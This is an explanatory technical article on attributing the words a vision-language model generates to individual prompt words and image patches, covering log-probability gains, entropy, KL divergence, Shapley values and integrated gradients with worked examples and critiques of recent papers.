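# Attributing Gains in Generated Text to Individual Input Words in Models That Read Text and Images

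## How the model writes, and what a contribution score is meant to say

A vision-language model takes text and images as input and writes text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and draft reports on medical scans. Input attribution estimates how much each part of the input raised or lowered the probability of each word the model wrote. A contribution score, or attribution, is the number a method assigns to one part of the input, either for one output word or for the whole output.

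People want these scores because an answer can seem to be based on a picture when it isn't. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked the leading models of late 2025 questions about pictures without showing them the pictures. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without any images.

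The clearest concern is in medicine, where a radiologist who reads "small effusion on the left" in a draft report needs to know whether the radiograph influenced those words. OpenAI still warns in its developer guide that its vision models are unsuitable for specialised medical images such as CT scans. Because one report can mix sound findings with invented ones, *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) splits each response into short clinical phrases and estimates the risk that each phrase has no meaningful relation to the image.

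### From a picture to a row of tokens

A language model works on tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in a model that also reads images, a vector (a list of numbers) representing part of a picture. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual way of producing these vectors. A visual encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It then passes the vectors through layers that mix information between them, so each vector represents some of the wider scene as well as its own patch.

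A further component projects these vectors into the space the model uses for words. As *CWCD* (2026) explains, the image tokens then have the same dimensions as the text tokens, and the system can simply join the two. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, writes the result as one sequence:

x = [v₁ … v_K, p₁ … p_M, y₁ … y_T]

Here the v's are image tokens, the p's are prompt tokens and the y's are the tokens the model writes. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) sets out the standard design, in which the model reads image and prompt tokens but generates only text.

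Patches and tokens do not always match one to one. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token therefore covers 16 patches, a square 56 pixels wide, and no score on the language model's input tokens can be finer than that. The number of tokens billed can also differ from the number of patches. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts 1,024 patches in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels but charges for 1,229 tokens, because it multiplies the patch count by 1.2.

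### Writing one token at a time

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model that has received "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks a token, here "all", adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Now "the" has a probability of 0.77. The words written so far are called the generated prefix, and the model takes both them and the prompt as input when it predicts the next word.

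With an image I and a prompt q, the probability of a whole response y is the product of these steps:

p(y | I, q) = p(y₁ | I, q) × p(y₂ | I, q, y₁) × … × p(y_T | I, q, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Underneath the probabilities lie logits, the raw scores that the model computes for the candidate tokens. A function called softmax converts them. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

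p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher logit therefore doesn't necessarily make a word more likely, because the other logits may have risen just as much. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, split logits into contributions from video, audio and text. To find which of these determined a word, they use the difference between the word's logit and that of its strongest alternative, which doesn't change when both logits rise by the same amount.

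Most of the measurements ahead use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, in units called nats. A certain token has a log-probability of 0, and anything less certain is negative. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a brown dog on a sofa with the two-word prompt "Which animal", and writes "brown dog". It gives "dog" a probability of 61%. With the prompt and photograph both taken out, it gives "dog" 5%. In nats:

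ln 0.61 − ln 0.05 = −0.49 − (−3.00) ≈ 2.50

The gain is the rise in a word's log-probability when an input is present rather than removed. Nats measure ratios, so a gain of 2.50 nats means that the word became about 12 times as probable. A word that climbs from 0.1% to 1.2% gains about as much as "dog" does, even though the model would still almost never write that word. Logarithms also turn the product above into a sum, so the gains of successive tokens add up to the gain of the whole response.

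Without the photograph, the model might well write "a cat", and its answer would then contain no "dog" to compare. Researchers avoid this problem with teacher forcing. They feed the original answer back through the model with the changed input and record the probability of each token in that answer, even if the model would have written something else. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of a whole image this way. They replace the image's tokens with padding, which carries no content, and record how far the log-probability of the original response falls.

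Under teacher forcing, "brown" is in the prefix both times the model scores "dog", and the model wrote "brown" with the photograph as input. The 5% therefore already includes any help from "brown". Some of the picture's effect on "dog" came through that earlier word, and the 2.50 nats leave it out. Yuan and colleagues show the same effect with a picture of an officer, where evidence from the officer's cap reaches the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge".

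### The table behind the scores

What attribution methods look for, in the fullest case, is a table with one row for each input token and one column for each output word. For the dog it might look like this, with invented scores in nats and only two patches:

| Input token | "brown" | "dog" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which" | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| "animal" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Patch showing the dog | 1.50 | 1.60 | 3.10 |
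| Patch showing the sofa | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Column sum | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 |

A reader who doubts the word "dog" can check its column, which sums to 2.50 nats. Most of that comes from the patch showing the dog and a good part from "animal", while "Which" made the word slightly less likely. A row sum measures how much one input contributed to the whole answer. The row for "animal" sums to 1.10 nats, nearly all of it in the "dog" column. The whole table sums to 4.50 nats, which means the prompt and photograph together made the complete answer about 90 times as likely. That total doesn't show whether the increase came from the picture or the prompt.

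Effects can also cancel out in a sum. An input that adds 2 nats to one word and subtracts 2 from another has a row sum of zero, even though it affected both words considerably. The columns add up to the gain only if the method ensures that they do, and many methods produce relative scores with no unit.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, give each input token one value per output token, as in the table. They divide each column by the sum of its absolute values, then average across the output tokens. This makes columns of different scale comparable, but an output word that the inputs barely affected then counts as much as one they affected strongly. Shen instead gives more weight to output tokens that the model was confident about and that are strongly linked to the inputs, partly so that invented passages do not dilute the overall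 map. This weighting is sensible for summarizing the response, but the separate columns are better for finding invented content.

Rows and columns need not be single tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which covers only text, mostly uses whole sentences as inputs and scores any stretch of the response given the response before it. For a word of several tokens, one can add up the token columns, though Cascone and colleagues use only the first token so that long words do not count for more. They also treat the generated prefix as a separate source. In the dog table, this would add a row for "brown" with an entry only under "dog", since a word cannot affect what came before it.

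No version of the table has a column for something the model failed to write, so if a report leaves out a fracture, no word's score can reveal the omission.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A contribution score is meant to show what raised the probability of a generated word. It is easily misread as showing what the word corresponds to in the source, or what the model would do if an input changed.

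Correspondence does not depend on the model. A person can draw a box around the dog and link it to the word "dog" without running a model, and this marking is a human alignment. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about attributions that pair a statement with its supporting sources, since those sources would still apply if another model produced the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that what supports a statement can differ from what caused the model to write it, as when a model misreads its source. A search for support may then find nothing, because the source does not support the false statement, while a search for causes should find the passage that the model misread.

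Similarly, a high score for the image does not guarantee that the thing mentioned is in the image. *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that mentioned a "ski" when describing a skateboarding photograph. The photograph contained no ski, but it supported the word through poles and the person's posture. For a bathroom picture, a model mentioned toothbrushes that were not there, and the support came mainly from the context.

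A low score also does not prove that the model invented something. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (Shen, Wu and Rajan, 2026) compares the probability of each generated token under a clean image and a very noisy one. In the phrase "Nintendo Wii console", only the opening "N" and the final "console" depended on the image. The pieces in between follow almost automatically once the model has started the name, yet a person would link the whole phrase to the same object. Across 500 photographs, most of the objects the model named, both real and invented, fell on tokens whose probability hardly changed with the noise. The paper also reports that about 95% of invented objects lay within three tokens of an unaffected token. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most tokens were unaffected and nearly any word would have one close by.

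Researchers judge contribution scores by how well they match what the model's computation depends on (faithfulness) and how well they agree with human alignments or expectations (plausibility). A method can do well on one and badly on the other.

Changing the input can shift a model's probabilities without changing what it writes. If "dog" drops from 61% to 45% and every other token stays below 45%, a model that always picks the most likely token still writes "dog". *ModaLens* (2026) reports this pattern in a medical model, where replacing a patient's scan with one from another study moved the answer scores even in cases where the yes-or-no answer stayed the same. The replacement changed 20.94% of answers when the model had only the scan and the question, but 4.26% when the prompt also included the written radiology report.

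Removing an input can also cause other parts of the model to adjust. Cascone and colleagues therefore distinguish a source's contribution in the original run from the effect of removing it. They expect the two to agree in direction and order but not in size.

The meaning of a contribution score also depends on which change to the input one has in mind. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. They replaced the radiograph with another patient's, which either matched the original on the finding in question or differed from it. Four systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the finding differed and only 18–26% when it was the same, so their answers followed the finding to some extent. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% when the finding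 differed and 13.6% when it was the same. Swapping the image affected some of its answers, but whether the new patient had the condition made almost no difference. A large contribution score for the image would fit either pattern.

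## Gain: how much an input raises the probability of a generated word

The 2.50 nats for "dog" compare a model that receives the prompt and the photograph with one that receives neither. To measure the photograph alone, one keeps the prompt in both runs and takes out only the picture. The gain of a source S for an output word y_t is then

gain(S, y_t) = ln p(y_t | S, R, y₁ … y_{t−1}) − ln p(y_t | R, y₁ … y_{t−1})

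where R stands for the remaining inputs, and teacher forcing keeps the generated prefix the same in both terms. Suppose that without the photograph the model gives "brown" 7% instead of 44% and then gives "dog" 9% instead of 61%. The photograph's gain is ln(0.44/0.07) ≈ 1.84 nats for "brown" and ln(0.61/0.09) ≈ 1.91 nats for "dog".

Gains add over the words of an answer, so the photograph's gain for "brown dog" is 3.75 nats, which makes the whole answer about 43 times as likely.

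### Sums, means and perplexity

Perplexity is a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(y_t))

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. For "brown dog", the perplexity is 1.93 with the photograph and 12.6 without it. The logarithm of 12.6/1.93 is 1.88, which is the mean of the two tokens' gains. Multiplying this mean by the number of tokens gives their sum, 3.75.

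Lee and Hwang (2026) call this log ratio Visual Information Gain (VIG) in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*. To check that it responds to the picture, they changed the image while keeping one question and answer fixed. The answer described a white cat sitting on the floor next to its bowl. VIG was 0.923 nats per token with a matching picture, 0.409 with a cat of the wrong colour, and −0.520 with a dog. The negative value means that the text was harder to predict with the dog picture than with no usable picture.

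Whether to take the mean or the sum depends on the purpose. A mean lets one compare answers of different lengths, but a single word that depends heavily on the picture has little effect on the mean of a long answer. A sum keeps that word's full weight but tends to grow with length. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, chose the sum because they wanted the total amount of image-related content in a caption. Their Grounded Perplexity Gain (GPG) is

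GPG = Σ m_t [ln p(y_t | image, y₁ … y_{t−1}) − ln p(y_t | no image, y₁ … y_{t−1})]

where m_t is 1 for tokens that count as content and 0 for the others.

### Gain, fall in entropy and KL divergence

A gain concerns only the generated word. Two other quantities compare the model's probabilities for every possible next word, and researchers often use similar names for all three.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next word: H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w). It is zero when one word is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The fall in entropy is the entropy without the image minus the entropy with it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

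KL = Σ p_with(w) ln [p_with(w) / p_without(w)]

The logarithm in this formula is the gain of word w. The KL divergence is therefore the average gain over all the words the model might write, weighted by their probabilities when the model is given the image.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only three words can follow "brown":

| Next word | With photograph | Without photograph | Gain (nats) |
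|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.61 | 0.09 | 1.91 |
| "bear" | 0.09 | 0.61 | −1.91 |
| "cat" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The gain of "dog" is 1.91 nats. The fall in entropy is zero because both columns contain the same three probabilities, with those of "dog" and "bear" swapped. The KL divergence is 0.61 × 1.91 − 0.09 × 1.91 ≈ 1.00. If the system picked words at random and wrote "bear", the gain would be −1.91, but the fall in entropy and the KL divergence would stay the same.

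Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, argue for KL divergence over entropy because the fall in entropy can entirely miss cases where a model confidently expects the wrong word from the text and the image corrects it. They also favor KL divergence because it is never negative, which makes it easier to use in training. However, it cannot show whether the image made the written word more or less likely.

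Their shortcut for computing it makes this worse. An exact KL divergence needs a sum over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from the written word alone. *PEAR* (2026), a later method for the same kind of training, uses the same formula:

v = r − 1 − ln r, where r = p_without / p_with

The average of v over many words drawn from the model's predictions with the image equals the KL divergence, but the value for a single word can be far from it. In the example, "dog" has a visual dependency of 1.06, while "bear", which the photograph made much less likely, has 3.86. The model writes such words less often, but they can receive the highest scores in the response.

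### When these quantities equal mutual information

The mutual information between the next word and the image, given the prompt and the words so far, is the average reduction in uncertainty about the word from learning the image. The average is over all the images that could accompany that text. Calculating it also requires the true text-only distribution, which is the mixture of the with-image distributions, weighted by how common each image is.

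Suppose a quarter of the photographs that could go with "Which animal" and "brown" show a dog, and three-quarters show a bear. For a bear photograph, the model gives "bear" 61%, "dog" 9% and "cat" 30%. The mixture is then 22% "dog", 48% "bear" and 30% "cat". Compared with that mixture, the two photographs give:

| | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Bear photograph | 0.17 | 0.07 |
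| Weighted average | 0.17 | 0.17 |

KL divergence and the reduction in entropy differ for each photograph, but both average to the mutual information, 0.17 nats. KL divergence is larger for the dog because the dog is the less expected picture. For a single image, entropy can rise, for example when a blurred picture makes the model less certain of an answer that seemed obvious from the prompt.

A model run without an image doesn't compute this mixture. It produces whatever a network trained with pictures happens to produce when it has none. In the earlier example it gave "dog" 9% and "bear" 61%, where the mixture has 22% and 48%. With those figures, the average KL divergence is 0.25 and the average fall in entropy is zero, although the mutual information is still 0.17. In general:

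average KL divergence = mutual information + KL(mixture, no-image prediction)

The last term is never negative, so KL divergence from a no-image run overstates the mutual information on average. The fall in entropy can overstate or understate it.

Several of the 2026 papers claim more than this allows. In *VIG*, Luo, Yi and colleagues (2026) define visual information gain as the fall in entropy at each token, equate it with mutual information and conclude that it cannot be negative. The inequality they rely on holds for the average over images, but they apply it to one image at a time. In their appendix, they acknowledge negative values for fewer than about 1% of reasoning tokens and attribute them to the imperfect model, the unfamiliar no-image input and rounding. Even a perfect model would produce some negative values, because a particular image can increase uncertainty. Their rarity makes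 the score easier to use as a reward, but the score is still not mutual information.

Ye and colleagues correctly show that the KL divergence averaged over images is mutual information. They then drop the average and call the result the exact information that the image contributes. The KL divergence for one image is a reasonable measure of how much that image changed the prediction, but it would be exact only with the true mixture. They use a no-image run and a one-word estimate instead.

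Lee and Hwang also write their measure in terms of KL divergence, and their equation is correct. They take the divergence from a target distribution, which puts all its probability on the reference answer, to each of the model's two predictions. With such a target, a KL divergence equals the negative log-probability of the reference answer, so the equation restates the gain. Chen and colleagues are the most careful, because they call GPG an estimate that depends on the scoring model and state that it isn't the mutual information of the dataset.

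### What researchers use the measures for

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, use the name Visual Information Gain too, which makes three papers in one year with that name and two different quantities behind it:

| Measure | Quantity | Over several words | Can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIG, Lee and Hwang | Gain of the words in a reference answer | Mean | Yes |
| VIG, Ge and colleagues | Gain of the words in a fixed set of texts | Mean | Yes |
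| GPG, Chen and colleagues | Gain of a caption's content words | Sum | Yes |
| VIG, Luo and colleagues | Fall in entropy | Mean | Yes, rarely |
| Visual dependency, Ye and colleagues and *PEAR* | One-word estimate of KL divergence | Separate score for each word | No |

The methods also differ in whether they replace the image with a blurred picture, a grey one or nothing, and this choice can change the scores.

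Lee and Hwang used VIG to choose training data, to try to stop models from learning to answer without using the image. They kept the 70% of image-based training examples with the highest VIG, and within those they trained only on words whose gain passed the same threshold. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open vision-language model, this cut the training words from 58.6 million to 38.5 million. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, rose from 28.6 to 32.7, and the share of hallucinated responses on another test fell from 71% to 63%.

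Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing words rather than examples. In Lee and Hwang's results, choosing examples alone did worse than ordinary training on two of the four benchmarks they compared, although they write that it did better on all four. On the multiple-choice test MMBench, it scored 57.6, against 65.5 for ordinary training. Choosing words as well raised the score to 66.3.

Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In this method, a model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers added the average fall in entropy to the ordinary reward for correct, well-formed answers. With this addition, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 64.9% accuracy, compared with 62.9% under the ordinary reward, and its reasoning shrank from 1,975 tokens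 to 1,524.

To test whether the reward simply favours confident writing, Luo and colleagues trained another version that rewarded low entropy with the image and ignored the comparison without it. That version scored 68.2% across five benchmarks, below both the ordinary reward (69.3%) and the full method (71.4%), so the comparison with the no-image run matters. However, they acknowledge that a confident misreading can score as high as a correct one, so the comparison doesn't guarantee that the model reads the picture correctly.

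**Judging captions.** Chen and colleagues asked which captions are best for training a model that generates images. They prepared captions in 15 formats, trained a separate image generator on each, and used a large vision-language model to compute GPG. Making ordinary prose captions longer raised the average GPG only from 106 to 113 nats and left the generator's training error almost unchanged. Adding fields to structured captions, which list objects, positions and relations, raised GPG from 112 to 211 nats and reduced the error. Across the 15 formats the relation was close to a straight line (r = −0.98):

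error = 0.4549 − 0.0000845 × GPG

The fit is strong, though Chen and colleagues trained each generator only once. The result also depends on whether the scoring model can interpret the captions. The correlation was +0.23 with one smaller model that could not interpret the coordinates, and −0.97 after they converted the coordinates to a format the model could interpret.

Reinforcement learning usually gives every word in a response the same credit for a right answer. Ye and colleagues give more credit to words with high visual dependency. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the standard method (GRPO) raised average accuracy from 27.3% to 43.8%, a gain of 16.5 percentage points. Reweighting the words added only 0.9 points, bringing accuracy to 44.7%.

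*PEAR* argues against using visual dependency alone, because words such as "since" and "therefore" hardly depend on the picture but often appear where the reasoning could go in different directions. It gives extra credit to words the model was unsure about, especially those with low visual dependency. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7%, compared with 50.6% for the standard method.

### Global and layout information

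Ge and colleagues add a third run to find out what kind of information the image supplies. They score the same text with the real image, with a plain grey image, and with the real image cut into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffled. With L for the average negative log-probability per text token, called the loss:

total gain = L(grey) − L(real)

global information = L(grey) − L(shuffled)

layout information = L(shuffled) − L(real)

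Global and layout information add up exactly to the total. Global information, such as colours and textures, comes from the pieces regardless of their order. Layout information comes from their arrangement and includes information gained by reading text.

They used this to compare a 323-million-parameter model that receives pixels almost directly with the same model behind a pretrained visual encoder. In nats per token:

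| | Documents, no encoder | Documents, encoder | Captions, no encoder | Captions, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, grey image | 1.62 | 1.75 | 3.29 | 3.61 |
| Loss, shuffled image | 1.58 | 1.62 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Loss, real image | 1.52 | 0.92 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Global information | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Layout information | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The two models do about equally well with shuffled images, so the encoder's advantage comes from the arrangement of the picture. Accuracy on digits that a model has to read from a document is consistent with this. The real image raised it from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it. Larger models without encoders do learn to read. Gemma 4 12B and two others had 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information on the same documents.

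In the caption columns, the total gain is 1.49 nats with the encoder and 0.68 without it, a difference of 0.81. Of that, 0.49 comes from better predictions with the real image. The other 0.32 comes from worse predictions with the grey one, because a model that has learned to rely on pictures predicts poorly without them. Ge and colleagues therefore advise against comparing total gains between two models. The same problem affects Luo and colleagues' reward, which a model can increase by becoming less certain without the image.

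### Which words gain most

Words for colours, postures and actions have some of the highest gains. Lee and Hwang report gains of 6.08 nats for "black", 5.99 for "lying" and 5.73 for "flying" in LLaVA's training answers, compared with 0.03 for "the" and 0.01 for "of". A gain of 6.08 nats means that the image made the word more than 400 times as likely. The difference makes sense because a question rarely reveals an object's colour, while grammar largely determines where "of" goes. The word ending "ize" had no gain, presumably because the first part of the word already determined it.

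Ye and colleagues found that a small share of the words in answers to visual maths problems accounted for most of the visual dependency. Numbers, nouns, verbs and adjectives had higher visual dependency on average than other words. So did words that GPT-5 had marked as impossible to infer without the picture.

They also compared real and invented objects in captions of 5,000 photographs. The real objects had higher dependency on average, but many real objects can still score low, as in the Nintendo study.

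Low-scoring words can still be important to the answer. Luo and colleagues ranked the sentences in their trained model's reasoning by VIG, deleted half of them and had the model answer again. Accuracy was 80.8% after they deleted the highest-scoring half and 72.4% after they deleted the lowest-scoring half. Many of the low-scoring sentences contained algebra that didn't depend directly on the image but was needed for the answer. Many of the high-scoring ones read a value from the image, which the model could read again. The low-scoring sentences were also somewhat longer, which may account for part of the difference. In reasoning from a model trained without VIG, deleting the highest-scoring half lowered accuracy more.

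### Restoring the image piece by piece

A gain compares a word's probability with the full image to its probability with no image, so it misses any changes in between. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* that the probability can rise as parts of the image are added and then fall as the rest are added. If "dog" starts at 20%, reaches 70% when the animal's head appears and ends at 20% with the full image, its gain is zero even though the image affects its probability.

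Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into regions, 64 in the main setting, and restores them one at a time. At each step it tries every remaining region and keeps the one with the best combined score. The score is high when the regions restored so far make the chosen words likely and the rest of the image, on its own, makes them unlikely. EAGLE then adds up how far each word's probability stands above its lowest point:

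influence = Σ (p_r − p_min)

Here p_r is the word's probability with the first r regions in place. With four regions and probabilities of 0.30, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20, the influence is 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.90. A word whose probability stays at 0.95 throughout has an influence of zero, which suggests the model would have written it from the text alone.

This score detects effects that a gain misses, but it doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell. A word whose probability drops steadily from 0.50 to 0.20 also gets a positive score. Because EAGLE adds probabilities rather than their logarithms, a rise from 0.1% to 1.2% adds very little to the score.

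The order in which EAGLE restores the regions also serves as a map of their importance. Researchers test such maps by restoring regions from most to least important and averaging the words' probability along the way, a measure called insertion. On photo captions from a 7-billion-parameter model, EAGLE scored 0.70, while two methods that use the model's internal gradients scored 0.56. The test somewhat favors EAGLE, which chooses its order by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. EAGLE is also slow. It takes 2,080 steps for 64 regions, and it needed 436 seconds where the other methods needed 22 and 63.

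EAGLE ranks parts of the picture but doesn't divide the prompt, and a whole-image gain divides neither. The 1.91 nats for "dog" are the gain from the whole photograph. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 22% with the photograph alone and 61% once the prompt is added. The prompt's gain is then 1.02 nats. The two gains add up to 2.93 nats, more than the 2.50 that the photograph and prompt produce jointly, because each makes the other more useful and both gains include that shared effect. Neither gain shows how much "animal", or any other single word of the prompt, contributed.

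## Dividing the gain among individual words and image patches

Dividing a gain among the inputs requires knowing what the model does with only some of them. A coalition is the subset of inputs that remain when the others are removed.

Suppose a photograph shows a green banana, the prompt consists of the words "colour" and "banana", and the model writes "green". Three inputs form eight coalitions. Teacher forcing gives the log-probability of "green" for each one, and subtracting the value for the empty input gives the coalition's gain, v. With invented numbers:

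| Inputs in place | v (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "colour" | 3 |
| "banana" | 0 |
| Photograph | 2 |
| "colour", "banana" | 2 |
| "colour", photograph | 5 |
| "banana", photograph | 2 |
| All three | 5.5 |

The word "colour" makes the model likely to name a colour, so "green" gains 3 nats. Adding "banana" lowers the gain to 2, because bananas are usually yellow. When the photograph is also present, adding "banana" instead raises the gain from 5 to 5.5, perhaps because the word identifies the object the question is about. The photograph counts as one input here to keep the table short, but the arithmetic is the same for separate patches.

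### Removing one input at a time

The simplest method computes a separate gain for each input, with all the others in place:

removal score of i = v(all) − v(all except i)

"Colour" scores 5.5 − 2 = 3.5, "banana" scores 5.5 − 5 = 0.5, and the photograph scores 5.5 − 2 = 3.5. The scores add up to 7.5 nats, although the three inputs together raised "green" by only 5.5.

As with the dog photograph and its prompt, the total is too high because the scores count shared effects more than once. Splitting the 5.5 nats into four parts shows how often:

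| Source of the effect | Nats |
|---|---|
| "colour" on its own | 3 |
| Photograph on its own | 2 |
| "colour" and "banana" together | −1 |
| All three together | 1.5 |

The −1 is the drop from 3 to 2 when "banana" is added to "colour". The 1.5 is what remains of the gain after subtracting the other three parts, which add up to 4. Each joint effect counts once for every input it needs, so the removal scores include the −1 twice and the 1.5 three times, and add up to 3 + 2 − 2 + 4.5 = 7.5.

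Each score still correctly measures the effect of deleting one input. Deleting only "banana" lowers the log-probability of "green" by 0.5. But the scores are not shares of a total, and one cannot add two of them to find the effect of deleting both inputs. The method needs only n + 1 runs of the model for n inputs.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, apply it to models that answer questions about videos. One adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the gain when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

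φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

The sum runs over all n! orders. Three inputs have six:

| Order of arrival | "colour" | "banana" | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| "colour", "banana", photograph | 3 | −1 | 3.5 |
| "colour", photograph, "banana" | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "banana", "colour", photograph | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| "banana", photograph, "colour" | 3.5 | 0 | 2 |
| photograph, "colour", "banana" | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
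| photograph, "banana", "colour" | 3.5 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **3** | **0** | **2.5** |

Every row adds up to 5.5, so the averages do too.

"Banana" scores zero even though it changes the answer's probability in half of the orders. In effect, the Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the inputs that produce it. "Banana" gets half of the −1 that it produces with "colour" (−0.5) and a third of the 1.5 that all three inputs produce (0.5), which add up to zero. Despite this score, the model does use "banana", which pushes it towards yellow when there is no picture and helps it use the picture when there is one.

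Pollard and Wray list four properties, often called axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- **Efficiency:** The scores add up to the whole gain, here 5.5 nats.
- **Symmetry:** Two inputs that have the same effect in every coalition get the same score.
- **Linearity:** The scores for a sum of two quantities are the sums of the scores for each. Since the gain of an answer is the sum of its words' gains, an input's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the words.
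- **Null player:** An input that never changes anything gets zero.

Because of efficiency and linearity, the rows and columns of a table of inputs and output words add up correctly. The converse of the null-player property is false, so an input with zero credit can still affect the gain, as "banana" shows.

The axioms also don't guarantee that a positive score marks evidence for the answer. In one multiple-choice question that Pollard and Wray examined, nouns such as "hat" and "fence", which appeared only in the wrong options, had positive scores for the correct option. The phrase "bamboo strips", which appeared in every option, had a negative score. Pollard and Wray think this suggests that the model picks its answer partly by comparing the wording of the options.

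### Fading the inputs in

Removal and Shapley values switch inputs fully on or off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which fades inputs in gradually. The method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount.

The gradient at the full input is often a poor score by itself. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

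Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way up:

1. Choose a baseline x′ that stands for missing inputs, such as a black image and vectors of zeros for the words.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, changing all inputs at the same rate.
3. Compute the gradient at many points along the line and average it.
4. Multiply each input's average gradient by its total change.

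With F for the model's output and α for the position on the line, the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Each token is a vector, so its score is the sum of its components' scores. The scores for all inputs sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If F is the log-probability of "green", this sum is the gain in that log-probability over the baseline.

To apply this to the banana, one needs to know how the model responds to inputs that are partly present, and the table of coalitions doesn't contain that. Let c, b and p run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "colour", "banana" and the photograph. The simplest function that fits all eight rows is

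F = 3c + 2p − cb + 1.5cbp

On the straight line, c, b and p all equal α. The gradient for "banana" is −α + 1.5α², which averages −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. For "colour" it is 3 − α + 1.5α², which averages 3, and for the photograph it is 2 + 1.5α², which averages 2.5. These averages equal the Shapley values.

Real networks need not follow such a simple function. If the third term is −cb² instead of −cb, all eight rows stay the same, but integrated gradients gives "colour" 3.17 and "banana" −0.17. So two models that respond identically to every combination of whole inputs can get different scores because they respond differently to partly faded inputs, which no user would send.

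Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods disagree more. The output is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is always smaller along the straight line between the start and end values. Shapley values give each input half because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. They write that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective, and the best argument I see for choosing one is how someone intends to use it.

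In practice, the methods differ in how much computation they need. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, however many inputs there are. But it also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service rarely provide.

### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose a photograph comes with a caption that describes it, and either one alone raises the answer's log-probability by 4 nats. Together they also raise it by 4, because the second adds nothing new. Removing either one while keeping the other leaves the log-probability unchanged, so both removal scores are zero. Each has a Shapley value of 2, the average of 4 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second.

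Someone who saw only the removal scores might conclude that the model used neither source, although deleting both would reduce the gain by 4 nats. The Shapley values, 2 nats each, add up to the full gain, but deleting either source alone would not reduce it by 2 nats. Shapley values also shrink as the number of interchangeable inputs grows, so each of ten such inputs would get 0.4 nats. This matters for images, where many neighbouring patches can show the same wall or sky.

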